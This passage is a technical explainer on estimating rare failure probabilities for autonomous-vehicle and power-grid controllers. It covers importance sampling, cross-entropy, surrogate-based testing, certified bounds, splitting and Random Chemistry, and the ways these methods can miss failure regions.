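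The 10 percent is one standard error, so roughly a third of such estimates would miss by more. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives a stricter rule that holds for any error distribution. If the variance per run is $vP^2$, then $v/(\delta\epsilon^2)$ runs are enough to estimate $P$ with a relative error of at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10 percent accuracy with 95 percent confidence, that means 9,000 runs with importance sampling here and 63 million with ordinary sampling.

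### When half the failures are missing

Suppose the controller also fails when the disturbance is below −4. The failure probability doubles to 6.33 in 100,000. But a bell curve centred at 4 produces a value below −4 about once in 1.6 quadrillion draws. After 450 runs the evaluator has almost certainly seen only the failures above 4, so the estimate is still about 3.17 in 100,000, half the true value. Its standard error is 10 percent, and a million more runs would reduce that error without correcting the estimate.

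The estimator is still mathematically unbiased. A draw at −4 would have a weight of $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion, and these almost impossible draws supply the missing half of the long-run average. They also make the true variance very large, but the error bar stays small because the evaluator calculates it from runs that contain no such draws.

The table gives the number of runs each sampler needs for a true relative error of 10 percent.

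| Sampling distribution | Failure above 4 only | Failure above 4 or below −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bell curve (ordinary sampling) | 3.2 million | 1.6 million |
| Bell curve centred at 4 | 450 | about $10^{17}$ |
| Equal mix of bell curves centred at 4 and −4 | 1,000 | 450 |
| 90% centred at 4, 10% standard | 510 | 7.9 million |

A badly placed $q$ can therefore be far worse than ordinary sampling. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a family of two-sided problems, the true relative variance grows exponentially as failures get rarer, while the variance that the evaluator measures almost always stays modest. The estimate can also miss much more than half the probability. If the lower failure region began at −3 instead of −4, it would be 43 times as probable as the upper one, and the same sampler would give an estimate of about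 2 percent of the true value.

In practice, the search used to build $q$ may have found only one kind of failure. In the truck study, stress testing settled on errors that shifted the other vehicle's apparent position to the left. A $q$ fitted to those crashes would almost never produce crashes caused by shifts to the right, if such crashes exist. On a grid, a $q$ built around heavily loaded lines would miss an overvoltage cascade like Iberia's, which began with lightly loaded lines.

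### What diagnostics can and cannot detect

Evaluators commonly check the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted failures that would give the same precision. If $z_i$ is the weight of run $i$ when it fails and zero when it passes, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i z_i\right)^2}{\sum_i z_i^2}$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 82 for 450 runs in the one-sided example. A value close to 1 would mean that a single heavily weighted run dominates the estimate. But $n_{\text{eff}}$ is still 82 in the two-sided example, because the formula includes only observed failures.

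Another check is to average the weights $p/q$ over all the runs, including those that pass. The average should be close to 1, because the expected value of $p/q$ under $q$ is the total probability under $p$. With 450 draws centred at 4, it is typically around 0.2, because the draws rarely reach the middle of $p$, where most of the natural probability lies. A low average is a useful warning that much of $p$ remains unexplored, but it is just as low in the one-sided example, where the unexplored part contains no failures and the estimate is good.

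Mixing some of $p$ into the sampler limits the damage. Let $s$ be the distribution that targets known failures, and let

$$q(x) = \alpha\,s(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x)$$

Since $q$ is never smaller than $(1-\alpha)p$, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With 10 percent of $p$ in the mixture, the largest possible weight is 10 instead of many billions. As the last row of the table shows, an evaluator who misses a region now needs about five times as many runs as with ordinary sampling.

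Mixing in $p$ can take many runs to reveal a missed region, though. In 450 runs, about 45 draws come from $p$, and the chance that any falls below −4 is about 1 in 700. A million runs would include 100,000 draws from $p$, with about three failures on the missed side. If there were none, the zero-failure bound applied to those draws would limit the probability of failures that $s$ had missed to about 3 in 100,000. The evaluator still needs enough draws from $p$ to support the claim.

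### Weights that multiply

The weight of a scenario with many independent parts is the product of the parts' weights. Every part the sampler alters adds variation to this product, even if that part has nothing to do with the failure.

Suppose each of the 186 lines in the 118-bus model grid is out of service with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, and the controller fails only when three particular lines are out together. The failure probability is then one in a billion.

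| Sampling method | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 100 billion |
| Raise the outage probability of those three lines to 10% | 100,000 |
| Raise the outage probability of all 186 lines to 10% | 16 trillion |

Each irrelevant line multiplies the number of runs by about 1.11, so 183 of them multiply it by 160 million. Altering every line therefore requires about 160 times as many runs as using no importance sampling. The same problem arises if the evaluator first draws a storm and then draws the outages given that storm.

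In driving, each time step and each other vehicle adds variables. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) explain that importance sampling loses efficiency exponentially as the number of variables grows, while ordinary sampling handles many variables well but rare events badly. They prove that when a few variables determine the failure, an evaluator can use importance sampling for those and ordinary sampling for the rest, though the evaluator still has to identify which variables matter. They argue that crashes fit this pattern because most involve few vehicles for a short time. Crashes with only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5 percent of fatal injuries in US motor vehicle crashes in 2018.

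### Fitting the sampler by cross-entropy

The cross-entropy method fits $q$ using simulation results. The evaluator chooses a family of distributions $q_\theta$, such as bell curves with adjustable centres and widths, and a severity measure $g(x)$ that rises as failure gets closer.

1. Draw scenarios from the current $q_\theta$, starting with $p$, and simulate them.
2. Set a threshold $\gamma$ that a modest share of the runs exceed, for instance the most severe tenth.
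3. Choose new parameters that make those severe runs as probable as possible, with each run weighted by $p/q_\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \ge \gamma]\,\log q_\theta(x_i)$$

4. Repeat with a higher threshold until it reaches actual failure, then draw a fresh sample and estimate $P$.

With unlimited data, this procedure finds the member of the family closest to the ideal $q$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the one-sided example, a bell curve of fixed width would be centred at 4.23, the average of the disturbances that exceed 4. If disturbances on either side cause failure and the width can vary, the best single bell curve is centred at zero with a standard deviation of 4.23. This curve covers both sides and needs about 1,750 runs.

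That solution is efficient only because there is one disturbance. When there are many, most draws from a curve wide enough to reach every failure region fall in harmless directions. A practical search may also find one region and then keep sampling near it. In a two-dimensional example by Arief and colleagues with two failure regions, cross-entropy with a single bell curve found only one of them. Its estimates were consistently about 50 percent too low, although their stated relative error was mostly below 5 percent. A blend of two curves gave good estimates, but an evaluator who didn't know the shape of the failure region would have had no reason to choose two.

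More curves don't always solve the problem. In the longer paper, Arief and colleagues tried a five-dimensional example in which the system fails whenever the disturbances, taken together, lie more than a set distance from the centre in any direction. Blends of 25, 50 and 75 curves all underestimated the failure probability, which is about 1.2 in 100 million, although their measured relative errors were small enough to look convincing.

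### Choosing scenarios with a surrogate

Evaluators can also build $q$ from a surrogate, a fast approximation of the controller that shows roughly where failures lie. This could be a standard car-following formula for a car, or simplified power-flow equations that identify the lines worth disconnecting for a grid. The full simulation then determines whether the real controller fails, so errors in the surrogate don't enter the estimate directly. They do make the sampling less efficient, and in the worst case they make it miss a failure region as completely as the bell curve centred at 4 did.

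Knowledge of the problem can matter more than the choice of sampling algorithm. In *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation*, Yang, Imberg and Flannagan (2026) used crash scenarios for driver-assistance systems to compare importance sampling with active sampling, which uses earlier results to choose the next simulations. Using domain knowledge to shrink the set of scenarios still worth simulating cut the error of active sampling by up to 90 percent. Dividing the scenarios into groups and sampling from each also helped. Active sampling was more efficient than importance sampling without these improvements, but the two methods performed about equally well with either one.

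### Altering one car at a critical moment

The University of Michigan group applies Feng and colleagues' principle to whole journeys. Its simulated traffic follows a model tuned to Michigan's crash records, and the sampler alters at most one vehicle at a time. At each step it gives every possible manoeuvre $u$ of each nearby vehicle $j$ a criticality:

$$V_j(u \mid s) = P_j(u \mid s) \times P(\text{crash with } j \mid s, u)$$

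The first factor is how often human drivers make that manoeuvre in the situation $s$. The second is the chance that it leads to a crash, which the evaluator estimates by replacing the software under test with a model of human driving. The vehicle's total criticality, $C_j$, is the sum of $V_j$ over all manoeuvres. If every vehicle's total is zero, the traffic behaves naturally. Otherwise, the sampler changes only the behaviour of the vehicle with the highest total.

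Liu and colleagues describe the altered behaviour as a weighted average of natural driving and the normalised criticality. With $\epsilon$ as the share of natural driving, this is

$$q_j(u \mid s) = \epsilon\,P_j(u \mid s) + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{V_j(u \mid s)}{C_j(s)}$$

The formula published in 2026 includes only the criticality term and sets $\epsilon$ to 3,000. A share in an average can't exceed 1, so anyone repeating the test should check the value against the group's published code.

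Suppose a driver in the next lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting in and a 1 in 10,000 chance of swerving. A cut-in has a 20 percent chance of causing a crash, and a swerve has a 50 percent chance. The cut-in then accounts for 80 percent of the total criticality. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the sampler makes the driver cut in 72 percent of the time, and a crash that follows has a weight of about 0.0014. If the driver does neither, that step has a weight of 10.

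Altering only a few moments helps limit the product of the weights, but the product can still become large. Five critical moments without a dangerous manoeuvre multiply the weight by 100,000. If a crash then follows from a cause that the criticality measure didn't capture, that one crash can dominate the estimate.

### Speed-ups and overcautious surrogates

Feng and colleagues reported in 2021 that the method sped up tests in motorway traffic by several orders of magnitude. The group's *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) reported speedups by factors of 1,000 to 100,000. The group used reinforcement learning to train the other vehicles on critical moments only.

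Later work found smaller gains and a serious weakness. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulated 20 seconds of overtaking, a scenario described by more than 1,400 numbers. In one test they built the sampler from a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car under test, and the estimate never reached the crash rate found by ordinary sampling. The method did not alter the traffic in situations where the surrogate would have stayed safe, so crashes by the car under test remained as rare there as before.

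Combining a normal, an aggressive and a cautious surrogate in equal shares corrected the estimates for all three cars tested. Each estimate then took 2 to 6 million tests, 27 to 36 times fewer than the 70 to 157 million needed with ordinary sampling. Adjusting the shares for each car increased the reduction to a factor of 43 to 46, but learning those shares took an extra 35,000 to 49,000 tests.

This evidence is encouraging, but the tests somewhat favoured the method. One of the cars under test was identical to one of the surrogates, and another used the same formula with different settings. The third was a separately trained learning system, and the method worked about as well on it. The method also requires the surrogates together to identify every situation that is dangerous for the real car. Yang and colleagues could check this because their cars crashed often enough for ordinary sampling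 to give the right answer, but the same check would be impossible for a car that almost never crashes.

### The Autoware results

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware on the Michigan group's 14 driving skills and in the altered traffic. A single collision in any test case counted as failing the skill. Autoware passed six: cut-ins, following another car, a vehicle drifting over while traveling in the same direction, pedestrians at crosswalks, a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, and traffic lights. The table lists the eight it failed.

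| Skill | Test cases | Share of runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Other vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Other vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

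These shares are not failure rates for real driving, because the researchers did not draw the cases from $p$. To estimate a rate, they ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps of the virtual test track, which took 936 hours. After weighting, Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles.

The laps also exposed faults in Autoware. A small path correction at a roundabout could leave the car stuck, which the developers fixed after the researchers reported it. Autoware failed to yield to aggressive drivers when it had the right of way. At one junction it stopped on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. The simulation gave the software the true positions of all other road users, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by failing to detect something.

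Such a high crash rate is a weak test of importance sampling. Ordinary simulation could measure it to within about 10 percent in 33,000 miles, whereas measuring the rate for a car as safe as human drivers would take 33 million. The surrogate also matters less when crashes are common. If Autoware crashes in situations that people handle easily, a model of human driving would rate those situations as harmless, and the sampler wouldn't make them more common. With three crashes per 1,000 miles, many would turn up anyway, but the sampler could entirely miss the same kind of weakness in a much safer car. The Autoware result shows that the method can assess a complete driving program and find real faults, but not that its estimates are accurate at the crash rates for which evaluators need them.

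Liu and colleagues also tried the procedure with real vehicles. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten test cases, five for each of two skills. A real Lincoln running Autoware drove among virtual traffic and had several kinds of crashes, as in the simulation. There were too few trials to measure safety, so the researchers present them as a demonstration that the procedure works on a track.

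### Why test ordinary driving as well?

Liu and colleagues argue that evaluators should test a car's basic competence in normal traffic as well as its handling of extreme cases, because learned software can fail unpredictably. They cite a study in which over 90 percent of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

The 90 percent figure is high partly because most driving is ordinary. If 99.9 percent of miles were unremarkable and contained 90 percent of the crashes, the other miles would still be about 110 times as dangerous. But an evaluator who wants the total crash rate has to count the crashes in both groups of miles. A sampler that concentrates on extreme conditions and includes too little of $p$ would miss the crashes in ordinary conditions, just as the bell curve centred at 4 missed the failures below −4.

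### An upper bound when failures may be missing

The search may find only some of the failures, so Arief and colleagues estimate the probability of a larger set that must contain all of them. That probability is an upper bound on $P$.

The method assumes orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if a scenario causes failure, so does every scenario at least as extreme in all its variables. A controller that passes one scenario therefore also passes every scenario that is no more extreme in any variable. For example, a car that copes when the driver ahead brakes with strength 3 and then strength 2 must also cope with strength 2 both times. The method has four steps.

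1. Run a first batch of scenarios with any search or sampling method, and record which pass.
2. For each passing run, clear every scenario that is no more extreme in any variable. All failures must lie in the part that remains.
3. Train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, then adjust it until everything it marks as safe lies inside the cleared part.
4. Find the locally most likely points of the set that the network marks as dangerous, and use a blend of bell curves centred on all of them to estimate that set's probability.

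The fourth step avoids missing regions because the evaluator knows the exact formula for the network's boundary, so an optimiser can find every relevant point. The third step keeps the number of these points manageable. In a driving test, the network's boundary produced 42, compared with 5,644 for the unsmoothed boundary.

In that test, a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model followed a human driver who changed acceleration at random every four seconds for a minute. Arief and colleagues say that checking whether the crash probability was below 1 in 100 million took about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for ordinary sampling. The bounds need not be very loose, since in their test on sums of random steps, the upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true value.

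The guarantee depends on the monotonicity assumption. The researchers plotted pairs from 5 of the 15 variables in the driving test and saw the expected pattern, which supports the assumption without proving it. It probably holds for a simple rule for following one car. The assumption looks doubtful for complete driving software, since Li and colleagues found that most of the programs they tested could pass a difficult case and fail a milder version of it. On a power grid, high demand can overload lines and low demand can raise the voltage too far, so neither direction is always more dangerous.

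If the assumption is false, a passing run can lead the method to treat scenarios that cause failure as safe. The supposed upper bound may then be too low, with no sign of the error in the results. The same can happen when the software behaves differently from one run to the next and passes by luck. The method also needs a natural distribution of a suitable form. The original version assumes Gaussian distributions, and the longer paper extends it to most distributions whose extreme values quickly become rare.

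### Guarantees for a limited number of runs

A more recent guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the failure region. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the mixture of $s$ and $p$ described above, so no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. They then prove that, with probability at least $1-\beta$,

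$$P \le \hat P + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted results in the sample. The square-root term is the usual allowance for random error. The last term allows for heavily weighted failures that the sample may have missed, and it grows as the share of $p$ in the mixture shrinks.

In the two-sided example, with 10 percent of $p$ in the mixture, 450 runs and 95 percent confidence, the last term alone is 0.19, which makes the bound about 3,000 times the true probability. A bound that loose is useless for certifying a controller, but unlike the usual error bar, it doesn't mislead the evaluator. A million runs would reduce the term to about 9 in 100,000.

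The proof requires independent draws from a fixed $q$, and the evaluator must be able to calculate the densities of both $p$ and $q$. The evaluator can use a search to build $s$, but must draw new scenarios to compute the bound. The result holds only for the chosen $p$ and simulator, so it does not correct errors in either.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a cruise-control system with a failure probability of 0.85 percent and a simulated drone with a failure probability of about 1.37 percent. At 99.9999 percent confidence, a million runs of the drone gave an upper bound of 1.38 percent, compared with 1.43 percent from ordinary sampling. The learned distribution $s$ missed some of the drone's failures, but the bound remained valid because the mixture included $p$.

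Those failure rates are far higher than the ones that matter for a fatal crash or a blackout. At 95 percent confidence, the last term is never smaller than about $8.6/n$, however well $s$ matches the failures. Certifying a failure probability below 1 in 100 million would therefore take at least 860 million runs, whereas ordinary sampling needs 300 million if none fails. The new bound is most useful when failures are common enough for ordinary sampling to measure and the evaluator wants a more precise figure from the same number of runs.

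## Splitting a blackout into stages

Splitting estimates a rare probability without changing the natural distribution $p$. The evaluator simulates the grid with its ordinary randomness, sets a series of levels leading to a blackout, and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next. Cascades suit this method because a large blackout usually develops in steps. For example, one line trips, its neighbours overload, two more trip, and then part of the grid breaks away. Each of these states is fairly likely given the one before, even when the whole sequence is extremely unlikely.

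### Copying the runs that get furthest

The evaluator first chooses a severity measure, such as the number of lines out of service or the demand lost, and a series of rising levels, the last of which is failure. Write $D_k$ for the event that a run reaches level $k$. With $m$ levels, the failure probability is

$$P = P(D_1)\,P(D_2 \mid D_1)\cdots P(D_m \mid D_{m-1})$$

The algorithm estimates these factors one at a time.

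1. Start $n$ runs from normal operation, and continue each until it reaches the first level or the disturbance dies out.
2. Save the complete state of the grid in every run that reaches the level. The share of runs that got there estimates $P(D_1)$.
3. Draw $n$ new starting points at random from the saved states, with repeats, and continue each with fresh random numbers.
4. Repeat until the last level, then multiply the shares.

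The saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next. For instance, if a relay trips a line after a certain amount of overheating, the saved state must record how hot the line already is. If the test includes a controller, the saved state must also include the controller's memory.

Every run follows the natural probabilities, so the evaluator doesn't need a sampling distribution $q$ or likelihood-ratio weights. *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020) describes this as a main advantage over importance sampling.

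Suppose there are five levels, each reached with probability 0.1 from the one before, and the evaluator uses 1,000 runs per level. About 100 runs, a share of 0.1, succeed at each level, and multiplying the five shares gives a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The squared relative error of each share is $0.9/(0.1 \times 1{,}000) = 0.009$. Over five independent stages, the squared errors add up to about 0.045, so the relative error of the final estimate is about 21 percent from 5,000 runs. Ordinary simulation needs about 2.2 million runs for the same accuracy. Three more levels would lower the probability to 1 in 100 million. Splitting would then need 8,000 runs for a relative error of 27 percent, and ordinary simulation would need about 1.4 billion.

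The exact spacing of the levels matters little. Wadman, Crommelin and Frank (2014), in *A Separated Splitting Technique for Disconnected Rare Event Sets*, cite a proof that the best probability per level is about 0.2. By the arithmetic above, a probability of 0.1 needs only about 10 percent more runs than 0.2, although 0.01 would need three times as many as 0.2. A short pilot run is enough to place the levels.

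### When the severity measure misses the path to failure

The 21 percent figure applies when every saved state at a level has the same chance of reaching the next one. Suppose instead that one saved state in ten is dangerous and always reaches the next level, while the other nine never do. The average chance is still 0.1, but the result now depends on how many of the 100 saved states are dangerous. That variation alone gives the stage a relative error of about 30 percent, compared with 9.5 percent if all the states were alike.

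Wadman and colleagues built an example in which this goes badly wrong. A quantity drifts at random, starting at the bottom of a valley at −2. A second valley lies at +2, beyond a low hill, and the system fails if the quantity reaches 4 or −6. Ten million ordinary runs gave a failure probability of 0.35 percent, nearly all of it from failures at 4. Failures at −6 had a probability of about 2.5 in a million.

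The obvious severity measure is how far the quantity has moved towards either boundary. With this measure, 67 of the 100 runs that reached the first level had drifted left, but only 8 were on the left at the second level and none at the third. Two-thirds of the states saved at the first level were therefore dead ends. The squared relative error was 0.069, more than twice the limit of 0.031 that holds when all saved states are equally likely to lead to the rare event. With a higher hill, the error was up to 15 times the limit, so an evaluator who trusted the formula would have reported an error bar nearly four times too narrow.

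Wadman and colleagues solve this by applying splitting separately to each way of failing. The second calculation discards any run that enters the first failure region, so no run counts twice. This works well if the evaluator knows the failure regions in advance, which is hard with a new controller.

The number of lines out of service is a natural severity measure for overload cascades on a grid, but it would have fallen before the Iberian overvoltage cascade, when operators were putting lines back into service. Runs heading for that blackout would have scored as safe and few would have reached the first level, so a typical estimate would be too low, as with a badly placed $q$. Splitting also helps little when a failure has no intermediate stages, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van half a second before a car arrives.

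### What a cascade simulator contains

The simulator determines which outages follow from which, so what it models matters as much as the sampling method. Eppstein and Hines (2012) describe a fairly typical simulator in *A “Random Chemistry” Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*.

1. Remove the lines that fail at the start, and check whether the grid has split into islands.
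2. Balance each new island. Generators change their output as fast as their ramp limits allow. If there is still too much generation, disconnect generators, starting with the smallest. If there is too little, cut all demand in the island by the same proportion.
3. Calculate the flow on every line.
4. For each overloaded line, add up the excess over time. A line 50 percent above its limit trips after 5 seconds, and a milder overload takes longer.
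5. Trip the next line to reach its threshold, and repeat until no line is overloaded or the grid has failed.

This simulator calculates flows with the DC approximation, so it can't reproduce a voltage collapse or an overvoltage cascade. It also leaves out growing oscillations and relays with hidden faults. According to *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (2014), more detailed simulators that model voltages but not fast dynamics still need awkward assumptions about how generators behave and what happens when the power-flow equations yield no solution.

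In *An Approach for Fast Cascading Failure Simulation in Dynamic Models of Power Systems*, Gharebaghi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2022) argue that only detailed dynamic models give the ground truth, but that the computation required has kept researchers from using them for cascades. They propose a faster way to solve the equations. Eppstein and Hines point out that even a full dynamic model requires guesses, because operators almost always influence a cascade and nobody can specify exactly what they will do.

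Some simulators, such as OPA, model both individual cascades and the much slower process by which utilities reinforce the grid after blackouts. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues applied OPA to a detailed model of the western North American grid in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*. A controller that prevents small blackouts might reduce the pressure to reinforce the grid, an effect that a simulation of a single cascade can't include.

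### Estimates of blackout probability

*Splitting Method for Speedy Simulation of Cascading Blackouts* (Kim, Bucklew and Dobson, 2013) applies splitting to a blackout simulation to estimate the whole distribution of blackout sizes. The approach needs a simulator with some randomness, because every copy of a saved state ends the same way in a deterministic simulator like the one above.

Subset simulation gets around this by varying the starting conditions. The evaluator simulates random conditions, keeps the most severe fifth, say, and nudges each of them:

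$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\xi$$

Here $z$ is a starting condition converted to a bell-curve scale, $\xi$ is a new random draw, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how close the new condition stays to the old. The nudged conditions replace the old ones if they still reach the current level; otherwise the old ones are counted again. Repeating this step, a form of Markov chain sampling, keeps the conditions that reach the level in their natural proportions.

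*Towards Efficient Probabilistic Simulations of Cascading Outages in Power Systems* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on the 118-bus model grid with two wind farms and two solar plants added. Demand, wind and sunshine varied at random, the same line always failed first, and the simulator then tripped the most overloaded line at each step. The goal was to estimate the chance of losing more than 14 lines. Four levels with 2,000 samples each took 103 seconds, compared with 956 seconds for 100,000 ordinary runs, and the distributions of cascade size from the two methods looked very similar.

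That ninefold speed-up overstates the method's advantage because the two estimates are not equally accurate. The event was not very rare, with a probability of 0.58 percent, and 100,000 ordinary runs measure it to within about 4 percent, while four levels of 2,000 reach about 8 percent at best. Ordinary simulation would reach 8 percent with about 28,000 runs in 4.5 minutes, so the speed-up at equal accuracy is less than threefold. The advantage should be far larger for an event a thousand times rarer.

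The same study shows that blackout risk doesn't have to rise steadily with any one input. Increasing the capacity of each wind and solar plant from 50 to 100 MW raised the probability of a blackout from 0.6 to 5.3 percent, but at 200 MW it was 1.4 percent. Bounds that assume risk always rises as conditions become more extreme would fail here.

Markov chain sampling can get stuck in one kind of failure, because a small nudge rarely leads from one kind to another. *Outperforming Subset Simulation by Skipping* (Wang, Dueñas-Osorio and colleagues, 2025) studied this on a 14-bus grid in which lines, buses and generators fail at random and the operator responds as well as possible. One hundred million ordinary runs produced more than 40 combinations of faults that cut off over 57.8 percent of demand, with a total probability of 1 in 100,000. Some had little in common with any other. Standard subset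 simulation tended to miss some of them. A variant that tries again after a rejected nudge found more combinations with the same number of simulations, 7,000, and its estimates were more accurate. The improvement was smaller for failures about ten times as common.

Importance sampling can also work stage by stage. In *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016) multiplied every component's outage probability at each stage by a factor such as 1.5, then weighted the results to correct for the increase. On a 300-bus grid with 24,000 MW of demand, 50,000 ordinary runs produced no blackout above 1,000 MW. With importance sampling, 2,000 runs produced blackouts of up to 1,400 MW, with an estimated probability of nearly 1 in 100 million.

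The most extreme probability may be imprecise, because it may come from only one of the 2,000 runs. A cascade of 27 outages would have a weight of roughly $1.5^{-27}$, or 1 in 57,000, so one such run among 2,000 would give an estimate of 9 in a billion.

The results for moderately rare blackouts are more convincing. Guo and colleagues also tested a real provincial grid in China with 1,122 buses and 52,000 MW of demand. For blackouts above 3,000 MW, importance sampling reduced the variance by a factor of 20. Ordinary sampling produced no blackouts above 4,000 MW, so it could not be used to estimate their probability. But for blackouts above 1,000 MW, which are much more common, importance sampling had about 40 percent more variance than ordinary sampling.

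### Small sets of outages that start cascades

Random Chemistry instead looks for the initial outages that start a cascade. Eppstein and Hines wanted minimal sets of lines and transformers, which cause a blackout when all of them fail together but not if any one stays in service. Their search relies on the fact that large random sets nearly always cause a blackout.

1. Disconnect 80 branches (lines or transformers) at random, and try again until the grid fails.
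2. Test random halves of that set until one still causes failure. Reduce the set in this way to 40 and then 20, then by a third at a time to about 5. Give up and restart after 20 unsuccessful tries at any size.
3. Put the remaining branches back one at a time, leaving out only those whose outage is necessary for the failure.

Each reduction discards a fixed fraction of the set, so the number of simulations grows only with the logarithm of the number of branches. The test grid was a model of the Polish network at its winter peak in 2004, with 2,896 branches, 2,383 buses and 24.6 GW of demand. Failure meant that at least 10 percent of the buses were separated from the largest island.

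| Branches in the set | Different minimal sets found | Simulations per success | Simulations per success, random search | Sets that contain a branch carrying under 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 336 | 151 | 12,476 | 12% |
| 3 | 25,059 | 251 | about 150,000 | 49% |
| 4 | 95,677 | 471 | not known | 62% |
| 5 | 27,171 | 1,884 | not known | 83% |

The last column shows that ignoring lightly loaded branches, as engineers often do when they look for dangerous combinations, would have missed half the triples and most of the larger sets. A quick linear formula predicted overloads for 186,428 pairs, but only 220 of them brought down the grid. It missed the other 116 dangerous pairs because it gives no result when an outage splits the network.

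The share of repeats among the latest finds also shows how close the search is to complete, and few other searches offer such good evidence of this. If half of the latest finds are repeats, about half of all the sets are still missing. The last 700,000 successful searches found no new pair, so the list of 336 is almost certainly complete for this simulator.

### From dangerous sets to a risk estimate

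Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, turned these lists into a measure of risk:

$$R \approx \sum_{k=2}^{3} \frac{\hat m_k}{|\Omega_k|} \sum_{d \in \Omega_k} S(d) \prod_{i \in d} p_i$$

$\Omega_k$ contains the minimal sets of $k$ branches found so far, and $\hat m_k$ is the estimated total number of such sets. $S(d)$ is the demand lost when the set $d$ fails, and $p_i$ is the probability that branch $i$ is out at a given moment. The first fraction scales the sum up to account for sets not yet found.

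The estimated risk from blackouts of at least 5 percent of demand on the Polish grid was about 50 kW of lost demand on average. A million simulations gave a 95 percent range of 50.07 to 50.36 kW, compared with 44.5 to 62.8 kW for a million with ordinary sampling. At 0.3 to 0.5 seconds each, a million simulations take four to six days on one laptop. After 20 million simulations, the range was 50.46 to 50.49 kW, entirely above the first range. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the first range did not account for uncertainty in the number of dangerous triples.

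The list also shows that dangerous pairs, alone or with further outages, accounted for 99 percent of the risk. Halving the outage probabilities of just three branches reduced the total risk by a third. However, Rezaei and colleagues had no failure rates for the Polish grid and assigned them at random, so this result illustrates the method and isn't a recommendation for Poland's grid.

A bigger weakness is assuming that branches fail independently, since storms that hit several lines at once would change which pairs matter most. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) therefore combines Random Chemistry with outages that tend to occur together.

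### Influence graphs

All these estimates depend on a simulator, but utilities also keep records of real outages. An influence graph summarises these records as a network in which each node is a line and each link shows how often the outage of one line leads to the outage of another. Linked lines need not be close together. Dobson and Carreras (2016) point out that in the western North American blackout of August 1996, outages spread to both nearby and distant lines in the grid.

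To build the graph, researchers sort each cascade into generations, groups of outages that happen almost together. In its simplest form, the strength of the link from line $i$ to line $j$ is

$$\hat P_{ij} = \frac{\text{times } j \text{ fails in the generation after } i}{\text{times } i \text{ fails}}$$

Because the links can be chained, the graph can describe cascades longer than any on record. If A has led to B in one small event and B has led to C in another, the graph gives a probability for A, B and C in sequence. As in splitting, this probability is a product of the probabilities of each step, but they are estimated from records instead of simulated runs.

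The estimate for each link is often very uncertain. If line $i$ has failed 20 times and line $j$ followed three times, the estimated probability that $j$ follows $i$ is 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 38 percent. If $j$ never followed, the true probability could still be as high as 14 percent. When two lines fail together and a third follows, the record doesn't show which of them was responsible. Chaining the links also assumes that only the latest generation of failures matters, although A is still out when B fails, and C may be carrying the power of both.

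### A controller that interrupts cascades

*Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from the influence graph but drops that last assumption. Its description of the grid includes every line already out and the loading of the rest. It also adds a controller that can disconnect one line or do nothing after each generation. Generations in historical cascades are typically 10 to 20 minutes apart, which is enough time for a fast program to act. Disconnecting a healthy line can help by cutting the path the overload would spread along.

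The controller was trained by reinforcement learning, starting from a policy of almost always doing nothing. Training and testing both used a cascade simulator in which an overloaded line's probability of tripping rises with its load, reaching 100 percent when the load is 150 percent of the line's limit. So the influence graph supplied the framework, but the simulator, rather than outage records, determined what each outage led to.

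In 1,000 random test cascades on the 118-bus grid, the controller clearly reduced the number of generations and line outages, but reduced lost demand only slightly. This is because the scoring rule deducts about 1 point for each new line outage and each further generation, but deducts only the fraction of remaining demand that is lost in each step. Losing half the remaining demand in one step therefore deducts half a point, less than a single line outage does. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that lost demand counts for less than the other terms. An evaluator who cares about blackouts would have to change the rule and retrain the controller.

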